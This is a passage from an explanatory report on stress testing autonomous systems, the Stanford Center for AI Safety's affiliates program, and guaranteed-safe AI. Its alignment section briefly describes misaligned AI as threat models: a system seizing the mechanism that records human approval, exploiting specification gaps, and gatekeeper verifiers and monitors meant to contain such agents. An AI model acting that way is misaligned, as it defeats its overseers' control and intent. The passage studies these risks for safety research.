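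Long runs are difficult for a similar reason, since every extra second adds disturbances. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, address this by making the sampling depend on the current state. Ideally, the sampler multiplies each disturbance's usual probability by the factor by which that disturbance changes the risk of failure. If a gust normally has a 10% chance and would raise the risk of a crash from 1% to 5%, the sampler should produce it 50% of the time.

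### An adversary that must stay plausible

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the disturbances as the moves of an adversary and train a program to choose them. The reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it ends without one;
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, added at every step.

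The logarithms in the reward lead the adversary to look for plausible failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest reward is the most likely. Without the logarithms, the adversary could succeed by making an oncoming car swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driving software could prevent.

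In the drone example, the adversary's reward for a gust of strength x is −x²/2, leaving out a constant. Two gusts of 2.5 give a total of −6.25, which is higher than the −12.5 for gusts of 5 and 0. With two gusts of 1, the drone misses the wall by 3 and the total is higher still, at −4. Without a bonus for crashes, the adversary would therefore learn to push the drone gently and never cause a crash. A bonus of 10 raises the reward for the most likely crash to 3.75 and makes it the best choice.

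Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which they received as compiled programs whose internal states they couldn't read or set. But they could control the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine its random draws. Repeating a sequence of seeds reproduces the encounter exactly, so the adversary chooses seeds instead of choosing disturbances directly.

It does so by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped computers master the board game Go. Each branch of the tree is a seed for the next second of the encounter. The program follows promising branches, adds a new one, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update its estimates for the branches it followed. When choosing among existing branches, it picks the one with the highest value of

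Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the estimated reward of the branch, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide. The constant c controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for rarely tried branches, which keeps the search from settling too soon on the first danger it finds.

### Stress testing ACAS X

The prototypes were versions of ACAS Xa, which advises the pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend. Every simulated aircraft carried the system and had perfect sensors. The pilots always obeyed, after five seconds for the first advisory and usually three seconds for later ones. The adversary otherwise controlled how they flew. A model based on US radar data supplied the probabilities for encounters between two aircraft.

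Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25. The aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the adversary then searched for the worst way to continue, so these rates do not measure the risk of collision.

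The researchers also compared tree search with random search on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions when given more time. Random search found none at any time limit they tried.

Many of the failures depended on unlucky timing. In one encounter, the system advised an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height before the pilot responded. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its advice too late. Other failures required such aggressive flying that the researchers considered them extremely unlikely in practice.

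A failure with three aircraft exposed a problem in the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs by telling one to go up and the other to go down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they avoid it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

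Lee and colleagues then searched for simulated encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. They found 28, which came from 10 of the 2,700 starting situations. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39, from 22 situations. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because the system tends to wait before it alerts, which leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

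This search shows how each system fails but not how often, so developers used ordinary simulation to estimate the failure rate. In the largest set that Lee and colleagues report, of 75 million encounters, near mid-air collisions occurred at a rate of 3.6 per 10,000 encounters for ACAS X and 4.4 for TCAS. Plain sampling is practical at such rates because about 280,000 encounters are enough to estimate them with a 10% error.

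### A commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tested these methods mostly on simple driving programs, which crash often enough that failures are easy to find. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied them to a commercial truck's driving software. Three of the authors work for Torc, which funded the research through the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

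In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors grow with distance. At 50 meters, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 meters.

The team compared random simulation with adaptive stress testing and a newer method, diffusion-based failure sampling. The newer method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors. It keeps the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats.

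| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Running time | Average log-likelihood of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours 14 minutes | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5 hours 32 minutes | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 3 hours 53 minutes | −1,491 |

The two search methods also needed 1,000 training runs each, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 hours for diffusion-based sampling. Even with training included, both found collisions in less time than was spent on random simulation, which found none. A simple driver model common in research crashed in 40% of random runs, so success on that model would have been little evidence about the commercial software.

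The 2,000 safe runs support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.15% for this scenario and these sensor errors. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million would take 3 million runs, or four and a half years on one machine at about 47 seconds per run. Many machines could share the work, but each new scenario or software version would need its own runs.

Adaptive stress testing is meant to find likely failures, but the collisions it found were much less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling. The penalty for runs without a collision helps explain this. In separate tests, raising the penalty setting from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with collisions from 45% to 96%, but the collisions involved much less likely errors. Adaptive stress testing also suffered from mode collapse, meaning it kept finding variations of one failure. Diffusion-based sampling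 found fewer but more varied collisions.

It found nine collisions in its 300 runs. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The team attributed the other five to the planning software, because the truck could still have braked in time. Another ten runs were near misses.

Warner and colleagues looked for shared patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, because engineers can't tell what to fix from a list of crashes. They used principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the few directions in which they vary most, and sorted the results into three groups. A typical sequence of errors from each group caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. The analysis also exposed a flaw in the search, which had added rightward errors that weren't needed for a collision.

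### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator may produce failures that cannot happen on the road and be unable to reproduce some that can. Warner and colleagues did not investigate this gap, but their choice of error model partly addresses it. They set an upper limit on the errors a sensor may have, rather than measuring those of a particular sensor. They argue that if the real sensor is more accurate than this limit requires, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation.

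A weakness of this argument is that the likelihood calculation treats the errors at each step as independent. The collisions depended on errors that leaned to the left. Independent errors would fall to the left 20 steps in a row only about once in a million times, but a misaligned sensor could cause this on every trip. An engineer who trusted the calculated likelihoods could therefore dismiss a realistic failure.

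The ACAS X simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so the sudden maneuvers it produced are even rarer in reality than the model predicts. It also assumed that pilots always obey an advisory after the delay, so a search in that simulator could not have found a repeat of the Überlingen collision, in which a pilot followed the air traffic controller instead.

Engineers can examine a suspicious failure by replaying it in a more detailed simulator or staging it on a test track, but they have no such check for a danger that the simulator leaves out. Black-box testing therefore gives better evidence that a system has a fault than that it has none.

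### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when a search finds no failure, there may be none to find or the search may have missed it. Engineers also cannot use the adversary's safe runs to claim a failure rate, because the 3-million-run calculation assumes that disturbances occur as often as they would in reality, and the adversary chooses them on purpose.

Corso and colleagues reply that confidence grows as testing continues, and that engineers can measure how thoroughly they have searched. One measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball of untested disturbances. A smaller dispersion means that every possible disturbance is closer to one that engineers have tried. But dispersion is hard to use on long runs. Even if only ten disturbances are possible at each second, a 50-second encounter has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, so any practical test leaves huge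 gaps. For systems with such long runs, estimating the failure rate is usually more realistic than aiming for full coverage.

Testing parts of a system separately can make the search smaller, and Corso told Stanford HAI that this was the most exciting direction for the field. One method in the survey runs a simulated car once with perfect vision and once with the worst possible vision. If a situation is safe in both runs, or unsafe in both, the vision network does not affect the outcome, so engineers need to examine the network only in situations that are safe with perfect vision but unsafe with the worst.

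Formal and black-box methods can also be used together. The survey cites a study of a camera-based taxiing controller in which Julian and others combined a tool for analyzing neural networks with tree search. The tool used the network's internal structure, while the tree search looked for a sequence of disturbances that led to failure.

All nine tools in Corso and colleagues' 2020 survey could find failures, but only the AST Toolbox looked for the most likely one, and only the commercial TrustworthySearch API estimated failure rates. Corso said in 2022 that methods for testing whole systems were not yet sufficient for formal approval. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) extends the survey's framework from cars and aircraft to ships, and notes that companies may hide how a system works to protect proprietary information.

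The survey excluded formal verification, but the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* covers both approaches in the same order as Stanford's validation course. It also covers explanation and runtime monitoring. Corso and Robert Moss, who worked on the survey, co-wrote the book. It is available as a free PDF, according to the description of a 2025 talk at JuliaCon, a conference on the Julia programming language. The talk used the book's methods to stress-test a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft.

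## The corporate affiliates program

Torc, which funded and co-wrote the truck study, joined the Stanford Center for AI Safety's industrial affiliates program as a corporate member in June 2025. Companies in the program pay an annual fee in return for events, contact with professors and students, and a chance to suggest research. In 2019, 68 Stanford departments took part in such programs and charged between $15,000 and $500,000 a year, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019).

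### Stanford's rules

An affiliate membership differs from sponsored research, in which a company typically pays a single laboratory for an agreed project. According to Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*, the sponsor covers the full cost and usually gets an option to license any resulting inventions. An affiliate gets neither an agreed project nor special rights to inventions. Its fee, less a university charge of 8%, goes into a pool for the program's work.

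The main rules come from Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982), last revised in 2019:

- Members may suggest research, but the professors choose the topics, methods and participants.
- The program must share its results with members and the public alike, in an open and timely manner.
- A program needs at least two active companies and two active professors. Stanford reviews smaller programs and may close them.
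- A public website must name the current members and state the benefits and fees.
- Programs must apply for renewal every year and tell the university about professors' other ties to member companies, such as consulting or owning stock.

A truck maker that wanted a report by March on whether its new braking software is safe could not order one through a membership. It could suggest that the professors study braking failures, but they could decline, and if they agreed, its competitors would be entitled to the results too.

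A member may pay more than the standard fee and ask that the extra money support a particular research area or professor. The program's director decides how to use it, and Stanford University's *Guidelines* forbid the company from attaching a work plan or deliverables. Under the same guidelines, visiting scholars from member companies may not carry out a defined project for their employer.

Stanford lets a program include open-source terms only with special approval, but the Stanford Center for AI Safety has offered them from the start. In its early terms, the center said its researchers intended to release any software under an open-source license such as BSD, which lets anyone use the code, even in a commercial product. The 2026 wording is similar. It covers software that the researchers release, so it does not oblige them to release everything they write.

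### How the terms changed

The early program had two membership levels, Associate and Core. The terms from about 2024 kept the same fees, but by February 2026 the center had three levels and different benefits. The table compares the early terms with those in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview*. The fee for a visiting scholar comes from the center's *Industry Affiliates Program*, a web page that lists the same three levels.

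| | Early terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | Associate $100,000; Core $300,000 | Supporter $50,000; Associate $150,000; Strategic $300,000 |
| Length of membership | At least three years expected of Core members | Three years desired, renewed annually |
| Say in research | Core members help define a flagship project | One research theme for Associates, two for Strategic members, who also help define flagship projects |
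| Say in leadership | Seat on the Board of Advisors for Core members | None listed |
| Visiting scholar | Included for Core members; extra fee for Associates | $75,000 extra for Associate and Strategic members |
| Contact with professors | Visits to Core members' offices | Arranged meetings for Associate and Strategic members |
| Recruiting | Student résumés for all members | Access for Associate and Strategic members |
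| Publicity | None listed | Logo display for all; recognition at the annual meeting for Associate and Strategic members |

The cheapest membership now costs half as much but includes much less. Early Associates received full access to the center's research, professors and students. Supporters now get invitations to events, a discount on some executive courses and a displayed logo, but no recruiting access or research theme. The top-level fee is unchanged, but a company that also sends a visiting scholar now pays $375,000 instead of $300,000.

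The list of benefits no longer includes a seat on the Board of Advisors, which was the affiliates' only formal role in running the center. The semiannual research retreats and the shared Slack channel are also gone from the list. Most of the additions are events and publicity, including online talks, a speaker series and keynote recognition at the annual meeting.

Other Stanford programs charge more. The AI Lab has a single level at $250,000 a year and offers further engagement for another $85,000, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates*. The lab's fee was $200,000 in 2019. A founding member of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, pays $5 million a year for three years. In return, it can use a yearly fund of $1.155 million for research and other activities that match its priorities, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025). That fund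 is almost four times the Center for AI Safety's highest fee, and it gives a company a more explicit way to steer research than anything in the center's terms.

### Members and sponsors

In February 2026 the center listed three corporate members. Torc and the consulting firm Accenture were Core members. That level was no longer in the price list, so they had presumably joined under the old terms. The third member, NRI, was an Associate. NRI is presumably the Nomura Research Institute, the Japanese parent of the security company NRI Secure.

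If all three paid the listed fees, membership brought in $700,000 to $750,000 a year. That would be less than $40,000 for each of the center's three directors and 16 affiliated professors. The fees therefore cannot pay for most of these professors' research, although they could matter a great deal to one project.

The center also listed two federal sponsors, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Its additional sponsors were Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, the Future of Life Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The overview does not include the dates, amounts or purposes of their funding. The heading describes them as current, but some of the list may be out of date, since the same document still has September 2025 as the date of the next annual meeting.

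Some of this support may have gone to particular projects. Stanford University's *Marabou*, an undated web page about the verifier, acknowledges DARPA, the National Science Foundation, Ford, Siemens and General Electric, all of which are on the center's list. It also acknowledges Intel, which supported the verification work before the center existed but is not on the list.

### From membership to research

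The clearest example is Torc, which said when it joined that membership would let it sponsor and co-author research. A week later, in FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez, Torc's senior director of safety assurance, described two techniques of interest. One detects images unlike those in a system's training data. The other is adaptive stress testing, which the truck study later used.

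Kochenderfer and others had developed the method for aircraft years earlier, so Torc's money seems to have changed where the researchers applied it. The results were not all favorable to Torc, as they included collisions that the researchers blamed on the truck's planning software.

NRI's connection is through Teruhiro Tagomori, who is listed under both Stanford and NRI Secure in the Marabou 2.0 paper by Wu and colleagues. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) lists the same two affiliations two years earlier. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, names Tagomori as one of that paper's four equal first authors.

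The 2022 paper extends the idea of verifying a network together with an image generator. The researchers trained generators to imitate changes such as fog, blur and shearing (slanting the picture), then checked whether any change within a set limit could alter a classifier's answer. They proved that one classifier's answer stayed the same for 76 of 100 images under slight shearing, but for only 4 when they doubled the limit.

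Many image generators end in sigmoid or similar units, and a verifier's approximation of these units can produce false counterexamples. The researchers' method tightens the approximation around each false counterexample and reruns the verification.

They tested it on standard public image datasets, which have no apparent connection to NRI Secure's products. The method later became part of Marabou, which has a BSD license, so NRI's competitors can use it free of charge. Tagomori may have been a visiting scholar from a member company, which would explain the two affiliations, but neither paper mentions such a position, and the center does not say when NRI joined.

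Accenture's influence is harder to trace. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 large organizations on how they manage AI risks. Four of its seven authors worked for Accenture. The others were from Stanford and included Kochenderfer and Kiana Jafari, now the center's executive director. About 9% of the organizations reached the top level for policies and management, but only 0.8% reached it for putting safeguards into practice, and none reached it for both.

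A consulting firm can benefit from a finding that companies need to do more, though that does not make the finding wrong. The authors acknowledge that respondents may have tried to look good, which would make the true gap larger. One of the center's four flagship projects, a framework for assessing whether an organization uses AI responsibly, covers much the same subject. The overlap is consistent with a Core member having helped define the project, but the survey may have had nothing to do with the membership. Stanford HAI says Accenture also joined HAI's corporate program and agreed to support faculty research on AI safety and trust. Accenture was also on the Stanford AI Lab's member list in April 2026.

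### How much influence members have

The center's overview offers prospective members "direct influence on research direction". It says Strategic members work with professors to define flagship projects that address the members' most pressing safety challenges. This is compatible with Stanford's rules if the professors remain free to refuse. The early terms also offered Core members a say in the research agenda, but stated that professors could choose their own topics and methods. The overview omits that statement and links to the university's policies, which still apply.

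The rules prevent a company from keeping results to itself, but they do less to protect professors' choice of topics. Professors who need the company to renew its membership next year have a reason to prefer topics it likes, even if nobody asks them to. This pressure is greater because the program has only three members. If two left, it would fall below Stanford's minimum and could lose its approval.

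Evidence from other fields gives some reason for concern. John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies research practices, told The Stanford Daily that company-sponsored studies are three times as likely to reach conclusions that favor industry. The figure came from a 2010 paper by Wolfgang Becker-Brüser, a German doctor, who pointed to causes ranging from biased study design to manipulated data. It does not measure bias in AI research, and a company may have more control over a study it sponsors than over the use of pooled fees. Ioannidis opposed banning affiliates programs and thought they could produce good research under clear, transparent rules.

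A sponsor would find it hard to bias a proof about a public network, because anyone can run another verifier on the same network and specification. The choice of specification is easier to bias. A researcher who wanted to please a sponsor could pick a narrow rule that the product was likely to pass, and the proof would still be correct. With commercial software, outsiders may also be unable to repeat the tests. Readers of the truck study can examine its method and assumptions, but they cannot check the collisions without access to the driving software.

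The center's promise about reputation is more troubling than its promise about research. It tells companies that association with its work signals a commitment to responsible AI "to regulators, customers, and the public". Yet none of the listed terms requires a member to submit a product for testing, meet a safety standard or act on the center's findings. Under Stanford's rules, membership should be open to any company that meets a program's obligations. A Supporter can have its logo displayed for $50,000 a year without taking part in any research. Regulators should therefore give no weight to membership itself and look instead at published tests of the company's product.

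Companies can also influence the center in ways other than paying fees. Marco Pavone, whose work on unfamiliar images interested Torc, is also a research scientist at Nvidia, which was not among the listed members or sponsors. Stanford requires programs to report a professor's ties to an outside company only if that company is a member, and programs report these ties to the university rather than on the public website.

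Rob Reich, who later became one of the center's affiliates, told the Daily in 2019 that the conditions attached to any program should be transparent so that outsiders can examine them. The center publishes its fees, benefits and members, which shows what a company can buy. Outsiders would also need the date, amount and purpose of each contribution to check whether the center's research topics have shifted with its funding.

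## Engineering safety and AI alignment

The truck study that Torc funded could simply define failure as the truck hitting the other vehicle. Chatbots have no equally clear definition of failure. Researchers who work on chatbots and other general-purpose AI often describe their problem as alignment, which means making an AI system do what its designers or users intend, even when nobody has written that intention down. The Stanford center's founders mostly worked on machines whose designers could specify the intended behavior in writing.

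### Two meanings of "safe"

In engineering, calling a system safe means claiming to have evidence that it meets stated requirements under stated conditions. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer described how the car industry gathers that evidence. Developers simulate first, deploy on a small scale, and expand as they learn. Waymo concentrated on places such as San Francisco, drove many miles there, and could use that experience to correct its simulations. Kochenderfer also said this approach is limited because wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, are technically very hard to predict.

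Engineers themselves use the word "safety" in several ways. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organized, groups the definitions by what the system must be safe from or for. Some concern the system's state, such as the requirement that a drone never hit the ceiling. Others concern attackers, and still others concern the people who deal with the system and need to understand its limits. Under this last heading, participants argued that a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reason should count as unsafe.

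The report describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots and control systems, because it depends more on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. But the robot's designer usually knows where it will work, whereas a chatbot's developer doesn't know who will read an answer or what they will do with it.

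For alignment researchers, this difficulty in stating requirements is one of two problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) summarizes the main arguments. To make an AI system solve a complex problem in an open-ended setting, designers must formalize what counts as a solution, and their specification tends to differ from their intent. Even if they specify the right goal, training can produce a system that pursues a different one. For example, a system that learns from human approval might take control of the mechanism that records approval. If such a system were also much more intelligent than people, people would probably lose any conflict with it.

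Most of the ACAS Xu networks broke property 2 in a way that Katz and colleagues later judged acceptable, which revealed a gap between the rule and its intention. That gap was harmless, partly because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the rule. Training a system to satisfy a flawed rule is more dangerous. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the harmful answers from a chatbot trained without it. If the developer then trains the chatbot to give the most popular answer that passes the filter, and harmful answers are popular, training will favor the harmful answers that the filter misses. The 1% figure will no longer indicate how often harmful answers get through. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target.

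### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to apply the engineering approach to much more capable systems. Their coauthors include Barrett, Wing and Seshia. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
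- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Wing's formula for verification, E, M ⊨ P, has the same structure, but using the verifier as a gate is new. Suppose an AI system plans tomorrow's schedule for a power grid. The verifier checks the plan against the specification, and the plan reaches the grid only if it passes. While the plan runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the world model. If they diverge, a simpler and more trustworthy backup controller takes over.

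The gate is meant to work even if the AI is misaligned or nobody understands how the AI works, because a valid proof about a plan doesn't depend on the AI's motives. The specification doesn't have to cover everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues require one that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to go further. For example, it could require keeping the chance of a blackout this year below one in a million, rather than making blackouts as rare as possible.

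They rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each scale.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
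| Specification (0 to 7) | A pool of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated search for failures from outside the system (4) | A proof concise enough for people to read and check (10) |

On these scales, the ACAS Xu properties are level 3 specifications, and a sound proof of one of them is level 9 verification. Adaptive stress testing is a level 4 verifier, below the level 8 that Dalrymple and colleagues consider necessary for a strong guarantee. The taxiing proof has a strong verifier, but its world model is weak because a trained image generator stands in for the camera.

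Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5. This seems optimistic, because level 4 requires a proof that the model is faithful to the laws of physics, and Bak and Tran assume in their model of an encounter that the intruder never turns.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest allowing a set of possible behaviors and proving safety for all of them. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for pilots, and their proof for VerticalCAS failed once the range of possible responses became slightly too wide. If the set included everything a person might do, it might be possible to prove very little.

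Writing specifications is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Under either rule, people would disagree about what counts as harm. Learning the rule from human choices doesn't solve the problem, because different sets of preferences can fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

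### Objections to the proposal

Critics of this approach mostly accept that its proofs would be valid, but doubt that they would apply to the physical world. No carmaker, for example, sells a car with a proof that it will not crash. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or a problem with the descent itself.

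Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is a fair answer in principle, but it requires very low error rates. If a controller acts once a second and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee is about 70% after an hour and 3% after ten hours. A 99.9% guarantee for ten hours would require a chance of error per step of about 1 in 36 million, and an engineer would also need evidence for that figure.

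They also reply, less convincingly, that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. An AI's world model could also be accurate even if people can't audit it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit, which makes biology a hard test of their approach. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Supporters answer that useful guarantees can be much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This guarantee would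 be valuable and could be proved without simulating a body, but the machine could still make dangerous sequences that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Supporters also point out that a proof does not have to simulate every step. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy E, where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point:

½mv² + ½kx² = E

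The weight can therefore never be farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. The certificates in one of the center's flagship projects use a related idea to keep a vehicle out of unsafe states. Such a quantity is easy to find for a spring, and researchers can train a network to find one for a vehicle, but nobody has found one for the effect of a chatbot's answer on its reader.

Supporters often cite bridges as evidence that formal engineering rules work. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. However, these rules work partly because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that met every rule and still collapsed. A misaligned AI would exploit gaps in a specification in the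 same way, and most engineering standards were not written to prevent that.

Software has a similar problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server would require a model of every server it might contact.

### The change of plan in Britain

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build such a system with Dalrymple as program director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing electricity grids and improving clinical trials. The program has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, but the plan has since changed.

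In November 2025 ARIA canceled an £18 million award for developing the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably emerge without a dedicated team. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA concluded was false.

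Nora Ammann, now the program's director, added in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Dalrymple is a technical adviser. The £18 million went to open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs.

Cybersecurity is the first application, and ARIA is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with an opposing team using AI tools to attack each product. An earlier DARPA program is a good precedent for this work, because its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

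This change makes the world model much simpler. People designed the instructions a computer executes, so they can describe the behavior of software far more precisely than the behavior of patients in a clinical trial. ARIA did not give this as its reason for the change, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But for now the program focuses mainly on proofs about software that AI writes, rather than everything an AI agent might do.

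Ammann's plan also depends on some success in alignment. It doesn't require anyone to trust the AI agents blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The thesis leaves open whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Another open question is how an outsider can know that a proof concerns the system in use. Someone using a chatbot over the internet, for example, can't see which model is running on the company's server. The program ends in late 2027.

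### What the proofs of 2026 change

The objection that guaranteed safety takes too much specialized labor has become much weaker since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of such labor, but expected AI to take over much of it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

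The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in only about 28 minutes. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also fully expressed its solution to another famous problem in Lean.

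The certification rested on four criteria: the statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Software can check the last three, but checking the first requires people who understand what the statement should mean. In this case, experts had already carefully vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared mathematics library. The hypothesis is also about numbers, so it needs no world model.

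A rule against harmful advice has neither advantage. The new proofs therefore answer the objection about cost but not those about specifications and world models. Ammann similarly says of the British program that as proof becomes easier, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For this reason, ARIA is funding tools that help people write and audit both.

Skill at mathematical proof also doesn't make a large language model easy to verify. A proof about a network has to account for its weights, and the transformers in the 2026 verifier competition were tiny. The workshop report calls formal bounds on a network's behavior an attractive idea, but says strong bounds are difficult to achieve for language models in practice. AI may help find better verification methods, as it helped write the verifier Vibecheck, but this would be a separate advance.

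Barrett has worked on the gap between intention and specification in code generation, where researchers can measure it. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023), which Barrett co-wrote, describes a method in which a language model produces a program, a formal specification and a plain-English description. A conventional verifier can prove that the program meets the specification, but the specification may still be wrong. The method therefore also checks whether all three agree, partly by having a language model reconstruct one from another and comparing the result with the original.

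Suppose a user wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A function that returns the largest number plus 1 could be proved to meet this specification. Reconstructing the description from the specification could expose the missing requirement that the result be in the list. On a set of textbook-level programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing human-written dataset. These results are encouraging, but a short English description of a function states intent much more clearly than any existing definition of "harmful" does.

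### Reading the model instead

Researchers might also be able to guarantee a network's safety by understanding how it works. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract an understandable procedure from a trained model and prove that the procedure is safe. If researchers could reliably read a model's beliefs, they could also check whether it follows a rule against giving advice it knows is harmful.

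Progress in 2026 does not support relying on this soon. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but a complete account has proven difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

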